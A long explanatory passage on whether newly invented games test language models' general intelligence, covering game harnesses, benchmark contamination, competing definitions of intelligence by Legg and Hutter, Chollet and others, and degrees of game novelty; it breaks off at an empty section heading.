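# Do new games test the general intelligence of language models?

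## Why language models are given new games, and what is disputed

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers now test them with games that are new to them, and some of these researchers treat the results as a measure of general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to handle many kinds of tasks. Critics reply that a system trained on text is the wrong subject for such a test, because much of what people can do, such as returning a tennis serve, depends little on written language. The argument and the objection each rest on several separate claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

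To make a language model, developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. The training program shows the network a passage, hides what comes next, and has it give a probability to each possible continuation. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable, and repeats this over an enormous collection of documents. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren’t people*, mentions books, blogs, fan fiction, technical reports and social media posts among these documents.

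Most models are then trained further. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly look for improvements in this later stage, called "post-training". People may rate the model's answers, and further training then favours the kind they prefer. Or the model works through problems in mathematics and programming, a program checks which solutions are correct, and developers train the model on the reasoning that led to them. Many models also learn from pictures, and a model that takes both images and words as input is called a vision-language model. "Trained on text" is therefore shorthand for training that starts with text but, for most current models, includes more.

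Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Many older benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, some of them from exams for people. These questions and their answers tend to be online, so a model may have been trained on them. Heaven reports that Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, checked for this in GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in 2021. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from the coding-contest site Codeforces that dated from before 2021, and zero out of ten later ones. A game invented after a model's training text ends is appealing as a test because the model can't have been trained on it.

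### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces only text, so it cannot operate a game directly. Researchers connect it to the game with software called a harness, which also keeps the model's notes. At each step, the harness describes the state of the game, the model replies with a move, and the harness passes that move to the game program, which updates the state.

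*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets up 118 arcade-style games in this way, with each scene drawn as a map of letters and symbols. The tiny level below is invented for illustration but uses the paper's symbols, where `a` is the player's character, `b` is wall, `.` is floor, `%` is a diamond and `e` is the exit.

```
bbbbbb
ba..eb
b.b%.b
bbbbbb
```

Along with the map, the model receives the rules in plain English (say, that the exit opens only after the figure has picked up the diamond), a key to the symbols, the figure's position, and a numbered list of actions: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for left, 2 for right, 3 for down, 4 for up. The harness asks for one action number and a line of justification. Suppose the model replies "Action:2", on the ground that the diamond lies below and to the right. The harness picks out the 2 and hands it to the game program, which moves the figure one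 square:

```
bbbbbb
b.a.eb
b.b%.b
bbbbbb
```

That completes the turn, and the harness writes a new message containing the new map. The game can be won in five moves: right, right, down onto the diamond, right, and up into the exit. A model that overlooks the rule about the diamond and goes straight to the exit gets there in three moves but doesn't win.

Harnesses vary widely in what they add to this loop. In the standard set-up of Li and colleagues, the model sees only the current state, with no record of earlier turns. The harness in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the legal moves and asks again if the model picks anything else. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses fast-moving casual games, for which models think too slowly. Its harness freezes the game every second, sends the model recent screenshots and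 the model's own notes, and collects key presses for the next second, divided into five slices.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games from a non-profit, is among those that give the model the least help. Each state is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and nobody tells the model the rules or what counts as winning. The instructions open with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and add little beyond how to reply. A program passes the grids and moves back and forth and carries the model's whole reply over to the next turn, so the model can use its replies to keep notes. The foundation describes its official scores as scores without a harness because it reserves that word for software with extra tools or strategies.

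The way a game is described can affect how well a model plays it. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) presented the same games as lists of moves, drawings made of text characters, and images. The models of that time made more illegal moves with the drawings than with the lists, and the most with the images.

### Narrow and general systems

Machines played games well long before there were language models. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) recounts that this was the first time a human world chess champion lost a match to a computer under standard time controls. But Deep Blue could not play draughts or write a letter, as Kasparov could. AI researchers call such a system narrow because it is strong only at the task it was built for. A general system would be able to turn to other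 tasks, as a person can.

Verma and colleagues trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who introduced it in the early 2000s because they thought the field had settled for "narrow AI". It usually means a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, though definitions differ.

Game-playing programs vary in how general they are. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but its designers had to shape its inputs and outputs by hand for each game. Programs for "general game playing" build those parts themselves from a formal description of the rules, so the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts them as more general. It traces such programs back to Metagamer, a 1992 program that could play chess-like games once it had their rules. *Measuring Intelligence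 through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) asked how anyone would know that an agent was truly intelligent, and explicitly proposed using games as a yardstick.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) reports that language models drew attention away from games. Language models later gave researchers a new reason to return to games, since they are not built to play any particular one. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* concedes that a specialised chess engine such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model, but still presents games as a signal of general problem-solving. Language models can also read rules in ordinary English, so the "Gardner test", proposed in Scientific American, reveals the rules only when the game begins.

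### The argument for new games

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

(1) General intelligence shows itself in how a system handles tasks for which it had no preparation.

(2) A newly made game is such a task.

(3) The score reflects the model, not the equipment around it.

(4) Results on a sample of games carry over to other new tasks.

So new games measure general intelligence.

The first premise defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems for which nobody specifically designed or trained the system, but other definitions exist. The ARC Prize Foundation states the premise in almost these words, and Verma and colleagues adopt a similar definition from François Chollet, who designed the foundation's tests.

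The second premise requires the games to be new. Verma and colleagues had a language model write a thousand rulebooks, of which 126 passed their checks. In one of the games, Number Duel, each player holds the numbers from 1 to 10. Both secretly choose one, and if the attacker's number is higher, the defender loses theirs for good. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio and keeps 110 of its 135 games private. Lukas Donkers, who answered for the foundation in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, explained that laboratories could train their models on the private games if they leaked. Even if a game is kept secret, it remains an open question how different it must be from older ones to count as new. Most of the 121 games in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) had never appeared in public, but they are variants of noughts and crosses.

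The harness can undermine the third premise by raising or lowering the score. An engineer who knows a game can build part of the solution into the software, so the score partly reflects the engineer's work. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues think this has happened with well-known games. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, performance drops sharply without the game-specific software. A badly designed harness can also hide an ability that the model has. That may explain the extra illegal moves in response to images, or the model may be bad at reading images, and the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

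The fourth premise extends the argument from games to abilities outside them. Ying and colleagues defend it most fully. They argue that people design games as miniatures of real activities and that games together cover nearly every human skill, so a machine that could learn any game people might devise and enjoy would have the abilities needed for life among people. Their own test used 100 casual digital games, which they acknowledge is a limited part of that range. Google DeepMind (2026) is more cautious about its game-playing agents and hopes only that harder tasks in games "may one day transfer" to real-world problems. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist whom Heaven interviewed, thinks it is reasonable to test a system on a particular task but not to use that task to make claims about general abilities.

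Concluding from high scores that a machine has general intelligence requires more of these premises than concluding from low scores that it falls short. The conclusion from high scores needs the fourth premise, since a machine might be good at games and at little else. If people manage a game at first sight and a machine does not, the machine lacks at least one ability that people have, provided the harness did not cause the failure.

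### The objection from skills without text

The reply also has premises.

(A) Much human intelligence does not depend on written language.

(B) Playing tennis is an example.

(C) A model trained on text cannot acquire what text does not carry.

So testing language models is a poor way to measure general intelligence.

Benjamin Riley, who founded the venture Cognitive Resonance, defends a view close to (A). In the essay on which Futurism based *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, he draws on neuroscience to argue that human thinking is largely independent of both spoken and written language. By contrast, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) ties human achievement in culture, science and technology to the communities of knowledge that language made possible. The two positions can both be true, since a person can think without words and still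 get most of their knowledge of physics from books.

Tennis is an example of a physical skill performed in real time. It supports (A) only if returning a serve takes intelligence as well as trained muscles and quick reflexes. The current tests leave such skills out. The ARC Prize Foundation made its games turn-based to favour reasoning over "reflexes", and Ying and colleagues, who cite the Olympic Games when they explain why games matter, tested only games played on a keyboard.

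Premise (C) is the most strongly worded of the three because it contains the word "cannot". Togelius and colleagues make a milder claim. They attribute the poor play they saw in unfamiliar games to training on text rather than on sequences of game states and actions, which left the models without the interactive experience that games require. Their claim leaves open whether other training would provide that experience. It also matters whether (C) is about text alone or about the models now in use, many of which have also learned from images and from practice.

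The objection's conclusion can be read in two ways, which call for different evidence. One reading is that language models are poor candidates for general intelligence. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, by roboticists at Brown University, takes this view, calling the models sophisticated "calculators" for words and denying that they are truly intelligent. Other critics have described language models as an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level intelligence. These criticisms don't fault the games, because a good test should expose a poor candidate. Togelius and colleagues doubt that language models are suited to new games, but still want games to stay at the centre of AI evaluation.

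On the other reading, the tests are at fault, because tests built around language models reveal little about general intelligence in humans or machines, whatever a model scores. The Brown roboticists also partly support this reading, since they reject Alan Turing's idea that a text-only conversation is a sufficient test of intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Heaven that an intelligence test means something different when a machine takes it than when a person does. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild holds nearly the opposite view, that building machines that do what minds do is an experiment in cognitive science and yields indirect evidence about how biological minds work.

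If the four premises of the argument hold, high scores on new games count against the first reading. They do not count against the second reading, because the dispute there is over what any such score means.

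## General intelligence as breadth of skill and as ability to learn

The first premise of the argument for new games is that a system's general intelligence shows in how it handles tasks it was not prepared for. Whether that is true depends on what general intelligence is, and researchers disagree about that. Some define it by breadth, or how many kinds of task a system does well. Others define it by how readily a system learns to do things it could not do before. A system can have one without the other. Similarly, a clerk with forty years in one office may do fifty jobs well but need months to learn another, while a bright newcomer who can do none of them yet will soon learn them all.

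### Reward in every computable environment

One widely cited definition puts breadth and learning into a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed the informal definitions of many experts into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then made each part of that phrase exact. An "agent" is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and an "environment" is whatever it has to deal with. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. A video game fits this pattern, with the picture on the screen as the observation, points as the reward and key presses as the actions. The agent's "universal intelligence", written Υ (upsilon), is

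$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment over an unlimited run. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
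- $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed idealised computer, the "reference machine". Computer scientists call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- $\sum$ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards from all the environments.

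Suppose one environment takes a 3-bit program to describe and another takes a 10-bit program, though real programs would be longer. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment adds 0.0625 to its score, while perfect play in the complex one would add less than 0.001.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*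 (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, has a very low universal intelligence. It earns a high reward in chess but little in any other environment, and chess has a small weight because it takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an extremely simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action in each situation. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

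This definition partly supports the first premise. No designer can prepare an agent for infinitely many environments one by one, so a high score requires an agent that learns from its rewards what each environment is like. But an agent with built-in knowledge of a common type of environment collects more reward there, and it ranks higher because the formula doesn't penalize preparation.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by the program's length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. The choice of reference machine also changes the program lengths, which can reverse the ranking of two agents.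 Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, but they had no elegant solution.

Some researchers still want a measure of intelligence that is not modeled on people. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes his team's test of abstraction and prediction, which is based on a theory of randomness and meant to be "agnostic" about human intelligence. Some newer language models did worse on it than older ones.

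### Breadth measured against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system must score all 100 points to count as AGI. Physical abilities such as motor skills are not included.

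| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | problems that habit alone cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
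| Long-term memory storage | learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently, without inventions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

New games belong mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, whose tests include planning a series of actions and working out an unstated rule from feedback. A player of an unfamiliar game has to do both. But on-the-spot reasoning is only one of ten equally weighted abilities, so a system that could not solve any new problem might still score 90, far above GPT-5 though short of AGI. A system with no lasting memory of what it learns might also score 90, and both models in the table scored zero for such memory. Weighting the abilities equally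 is a choice to favour breadth. Someone who thought learning mattered most would choose other weights and might rank the same systems differently.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", which Salvaggio (2026) quotes and disputes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth is strong performance within them. They set no pass mark for what is sufficient and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

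Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge the intelligence of machines as we judge that of people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that we infer other people's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. In their view, no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models have reached the lower two tiers and that nobody should demand the highest.

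*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article slips from general intelligence to AGI. This matters because a system might be general without being at the human level. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a different complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that the term AGI originally referred to flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that success on fixed sets of tasks is no substitute. In effect, they use the first premise against a verdict based on breadth.

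The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues against the rule of treating machines and people alike. He points out that a large enough look-up table, which pairs every possible input with a stored reply, could handle any task posed through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. The usual reply is that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe. Maudlin's point still holds, because it concerns what the behaviour is evidence of. If an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, then how a particular system produced it is relevant.

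### How developers buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a more practical version of this argument, which explains the reasoning behind the first premise. He notes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability to learn, which could have produced many other skills. We are therefore right to think a good chess player intelligent. We can't infer the same about a machine that plays well, because its developers can give it the skill in other ways.

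Developers can build knowledge into a program. An engineer might work out how to solve a puzzle from an intelligence test and write the solution as a program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of this kind. Chollet says that in such a case the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof.

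Developers can also supply unlimited practice. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with the right action for each, then responds to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. Given enough examples, this program could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would not get any better at handling situations unlike those examples. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and was limited to 16 of its more than 100 characters. It beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play, but ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

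Chollet concludes from this that even great skill at a task known in advance does not show intelligence. A test must account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the test differs from that practice.

### Priors, experience and generalisation

Chollet defines these three quantities by reference to a "solution", the shortest program that performs a task to a chosen standard.

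"Priors" are the share of the information in the solution that the system contains before it begins to practise. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system learning a maze game is penalised for knowing about mazes but hardly at all for knowing Roman history.

"Experience" is the relevant information the system gets from practice that is still new to it, again measured relative to the information in the solution. Repeating a lesson adds to experience only until the system has learned all of it, so a fast learner might have ten rounds counted and a slow learner a hundred.

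"Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution that remains to be worked out by someone who has both the initial system and the simplest program that was perfect in practice. It is 0 if that program also succeeds in the test, and it approaches 1 as the test demands more that practice did not teach. (Chollet's wording calls it the share "explained" by practice, but his formula gives the unexplained share, and so do his examples.)

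Including the initial system matters because developers may have foreseen what the system itself has never met. Chollet therefore distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, to situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalisation, to situations new to its developers as well. He also describes four degrees:

- None: a program plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation, so nothing can surprise it.
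- Local: a program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs labels new photographs of cats and dogs.
- Broad: a robot walks into a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It copes with situations that its makers could not foresee, within one area of activity.
- Extreme: a system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except living things, such as people.

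He uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation within the range of tasks that people can take on. New levels of a familiar game test only local generalisation, so he was unimpressed by several game benchmarks of the time.

### The measure, with an example

For a single task, a simplified form of Chollet's measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

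The full measure takes the expected value of each task's result over the courses of practice that the system might go through. It then multiplies each expected value by the value that the tester places on the task, and averages over all the tasks in a chosen range.

Suppose three systems learn the same new game until each can win 80% of unseen levels, so each has a skill of 0.8, and every round of practice gives a learner 0.02 of new, relevant information. System A starts with priors of 0.2 and needs 40 rounds, so its experience is 0.8. System B has the same priors but needs 90 rounds, so its experience is 1.8. Engineers who knew the game built most of the solution into System C, so it starts with priors of 0.9 and needs only five rounds. System C also has very little left to generalise to.

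| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

A, B and C would tie on a test of skill. On Chollet's measure, A scores twice as high as B because it reached the same skill with half as much information. C comes last by a wide margin, although it practised least and would have come first if the tester had counted only rounds of practice.

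Nobody can calculate this measure exactly for real systems because, like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. In practice, Chollet advises choosing systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it. To compare machines with people, he recommends tasks that presuppose only what people seem to know from birth: that the world contains lasting objects, that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He excludes language and learned symbols such as arrows.

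Chollet also attributes skill to the finished program and intelligence to the learning process that produced it. This distinction was easy to draw for older game-playing networks, since training was the learning process and the finished network was its product. It is harder to draw for a language model, which is the product of training but is also the learner when it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game during play. When the model is treated as the learner, anything relevant to the game that it took from its training text counts among its priors.

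### Whether knowledge is part of intelligence

Dividing by priors and experience treats knowledge as an advantage to correct for, though many people would call it part of intelligence. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skills. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30 of their 100 points to general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. Chollet would leave crystallised abilities out of tests for general AI because, he argues, a system that acquires skills efficiently should have no trouble developing them.

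That answer covers what a system could learn to do, but someone choosing a doctor or a translator cares more about what the candidate can do now. Knowledge also makes learning easier, as when a chess player picks up a variant of chess in minutes. Chollet acknowledges in a footnote that this makes the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning partly subjective. The boundary is especially hard to find in a language model, which got its facts and its methods of reasoning from the same training.

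The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet could accept this, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only true one. The first premise then holds in a weaker form. Success at unfamiliar tasks is evidence of general intelligence, but a system may have a good deal of intelligence that such tasks don't reveal.

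### Which resource to count

The same dialogue discusses what "efficiency" means in Chollet's definition. He counts information, but he lists other things a tester might count: computation, time, energy, and the risk a learner runs while gaining experience. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose System A computes for an hour on each of its 40 rounds and System B for a minute on each of its 90. A still uses information more efficiently, but it takes 40 hours, while B finishes in an hour and a half. Chollet prefers information because he thinks it is the most useful guide for research at present, and he expects other measures to suit particular applications. ARC-AGI-3 uses another measure, the number of moves.

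Chen and colleagues question whether efficient learning matters at all. Critics had objected that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. In the passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, commenting there, thinks this misjudges the size of the gap. A child learns a language from so much less data than the billions of items a model needs that she thinks the child recognises patterns while the model relies on sheer quantity.

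The chess example is correct about chess, but if both masters now took up Go, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. They would be betting on the ability to learn quickly, which is what Chollet means by intelligence, whereas Chen and colleagues mean the abilities a system has, however it got them. No game result could settle this disagreement, because both sides would accept the result and describe it differently.

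### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject measuring intelligence with a single number, as all the formulas above do. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the more kinds of goal and environment it covers. There are enormously many kinds of both, and they see no principled way to weight them. One scoring scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally plausible scheme would give it a very different figure.

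People learn to speak easily but can keep only a few things in mind at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, superhuman in some respects and inept in others, which they call "strange intelligence". For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no change but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Some critics conclude that the program never understood what the photograph showed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 which found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that human eyes miss. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and that nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

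A bizarre failure at one or a few games is not good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, nor is great success at a few games good evidence that it has abilities like ours in all areas.

Chollet had already granted much of this. He says that general intelligence is a matter of degree and relative to a range of tasks, and that valuing one range over another is subjective. He also doesn't think that people are general in an absolute sense. They easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He concludes that testers should openly use human tasks as their frame of reference, since that is the only range people can judge. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid the subjective choice by giving simpler tasks more weight, but how simple a task is depends on the choice of reference machine,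 so some arbitrariness remains.

The objection is strongest against overall rankings. If two learners with similar priors reach the same skill at the same game, and one needs half the practice, that one learned the game more efficiently, regardless of how much weight chess should get relative to conversation. The weights matter when someone combines results from different tasks to call one system more intelligent in general.

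### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can stand for the rest (stability), and that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence (realism). They would keep only the first assumption, drop the word "intelligence", and measure generality.

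As part of their case, they compared models' scores on two earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of grid puzzles, with the same models' standing on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. A model that did better on the puzzles was not necessarily the one people preferred. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle score, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

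They also offer a thought experiment in which three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good average performance across all three sports, and the robot adapts well. Another designs only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The last looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails, because the sports have incompatible requirements. The authors stipulate this incompatibility, so the story illustrates their view without proving it. The successful robot also learns something that transfers flexibly between sports, and a defender of intelligence could say that this is the underlying property.

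Their basic definition of generality is a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is a task, $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance on that task from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. A model that fails only the hardest tasks may have the same average performance as one that fails only trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty and measure how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale. They call a model more general when this spread is smaller.

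That second measure has to be reported together with the level of success. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets only about 1.2, although it can do more. Someone also has to choose $Q$, which is the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel saw no way to avoid. Nothing in the definition prevents developers from preparing a model for the specific tasks. A look-up table that covered every task in the range would have a perfect average, so the tester would still need tasks for which nobody had prepared the model.

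### What a tester would do with a new game

Suppose a studio makes a puzzle game in which players must discover the rules, and a tester wants to use it to assess a language model.

Chen and colleagues would treat the game's result as one more piece of evidence, alongside what is already known about the model's mathematics, writing and practical reasoning. A poor result would not cancel that other evidence. A tester who followed Hendrycks and colleagues would count the game as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, where it could affect at most 10 points. They might also bring the game back after a break to see whether the model still knew the rules, since lasting memory is scored separately.

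On Legg and Hutter's definition, a game from a studio is just one environment among infinitely many. It probably has a small weight, since a game with graphics and several levels takes a long program to describe. The tester would do better to have a computer generate thousands of mostly tiny environments and add up the model's weighted rewards.

Dhar and colleagues would have the tester place the game on a scale of difficulty with many other tasks and find the level at which the model stops succeeding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would have the tester describe what the model managed and failed to do, without calculating a total score or judging the whole system by an odd mistake.

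The first premise is nearly true by definition on Chollet's account, which also requires the most of the tester. The tester would have to measure how much practice the model needs to reach a set standard, not only its final score, and compare that with how much practice people need. The game should not require knowledge that only people or only the model has. Neither the model nor its developers should have seen the game before, or one so similar that its solution carries over.

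## What makes a game new to a language model

How new a game is to a language model depends less on when it was made than on how much it differs from what was in the model's training data. That data includes text about a great many games, so even a day-old game can be familiar if it closely resembles older ones. The second premise of the argument for new games, that a system has had no preparation for a newly made game, therefore may not hold.

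### Four degrees of newness

In one small game, a figure must pick up a diamond before the exit opens. The smallest change a tester can make to renew the game is to draw a new level, with the walls and the diamond in other places. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes several older benchmarks that changed the starting position or the look of the scene but kept the rules and the goal. A player who wins on a new level has learned the game and not just one route through it, but the win is no evidence about how the player would cope with other rules.

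The tester could instead make a variant by changing a rule, so that the exit opens only if the figure has never touched the diamond. Martin Gardner, who wrote for Scientific American, described variants of noughts and crosses almost 70 years ago, including one in which the first player to get three in a row loses. Variants test whether a model follows the changed rule or plays the ordinary game out of habit. If a model completes a row in Gardner's variant, it hasn't followed the rule. Playing well shows that it has, though it may have borrowed everything else from the ordinary game.

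A game can also have new rules within a familiar genre. In Prime Claim, one of the games a language model invented for Verma and colleagues, two players take turns claiming the whole numbers from 1 to 25. Each number adds its value to the player's score, but a number that isn't prime also gives the opponent the sum of its factors. No strategy guide exists for this game, so a good player has to plan from the rules. The arithmetic and turn-taking are still familiar.

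Finally, the tester can show the player a game without giving its rules or its goal, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. The player has to work these out by trying things, so success is evidence that it can explore and draw conclusions from the results. Failure is harder to interpret, because the player may never have discovered the goal, or may have discovered it but planned badly. A tester could tell these cases apart by revealing the rules after a failure and letting the player try again.

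A demanding test needs rules that are both hidden and unlike those of games the model has learned. If a tester hid the rules of ordinary noughts and crosses, a model would only have to recognise the game to have a perfect strategy for it.

### Revealing the rules at the start

Researchers in general game playing write programs meant to play any game from a description of its rules. At their annual international competition, which ran from 2005 to 2016 according to *Regular Games* (2025), they tried to prevent preparation by giving the programs the rules only when a game began. The rules came in a formal language, as a list of logical facts and conditions. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) explains that a game's author chooses almost all the names in such a description. The author could therefore replace "king" with a meaningless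 string, and a program that works from the logic alone would play just as well.

In Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, Vinay K. Chaudhri, who previously led AI research at SRI International, proposes the "Gardner test", which would do the same with rules in plain English. A player who breaks a single rule fails. Chaudhri thinks language models treat instructions as suggestions, and he worries about systems that might one day apply rules of engagement or control programmable money. The harness of Verma and colleagues would not work for his test because it lists the legal moves, so the model doesn't have to work out what the rules allow.

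Chaudhri suggests starting with staples of the competitions, such as Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, and with games from Gardner's writings. If the rules are revealed only at the last moment, Connect Four is new to a program that has no information about any game. But a language model was probably trained on advice about Connect Four, and it can recognise the game from its rules, so only unpublished variants would be new to it.

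A large collection doesn't solve this problem either. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 360 games built from Wikipedia's descriptions of their rules, including Achi, a board game from Ghana. The researchers checked that related card games differed in how they work, but that doesn't make the games new to a language model, which has very likely read the same Wikipedia articles.

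### Games invented by a language model

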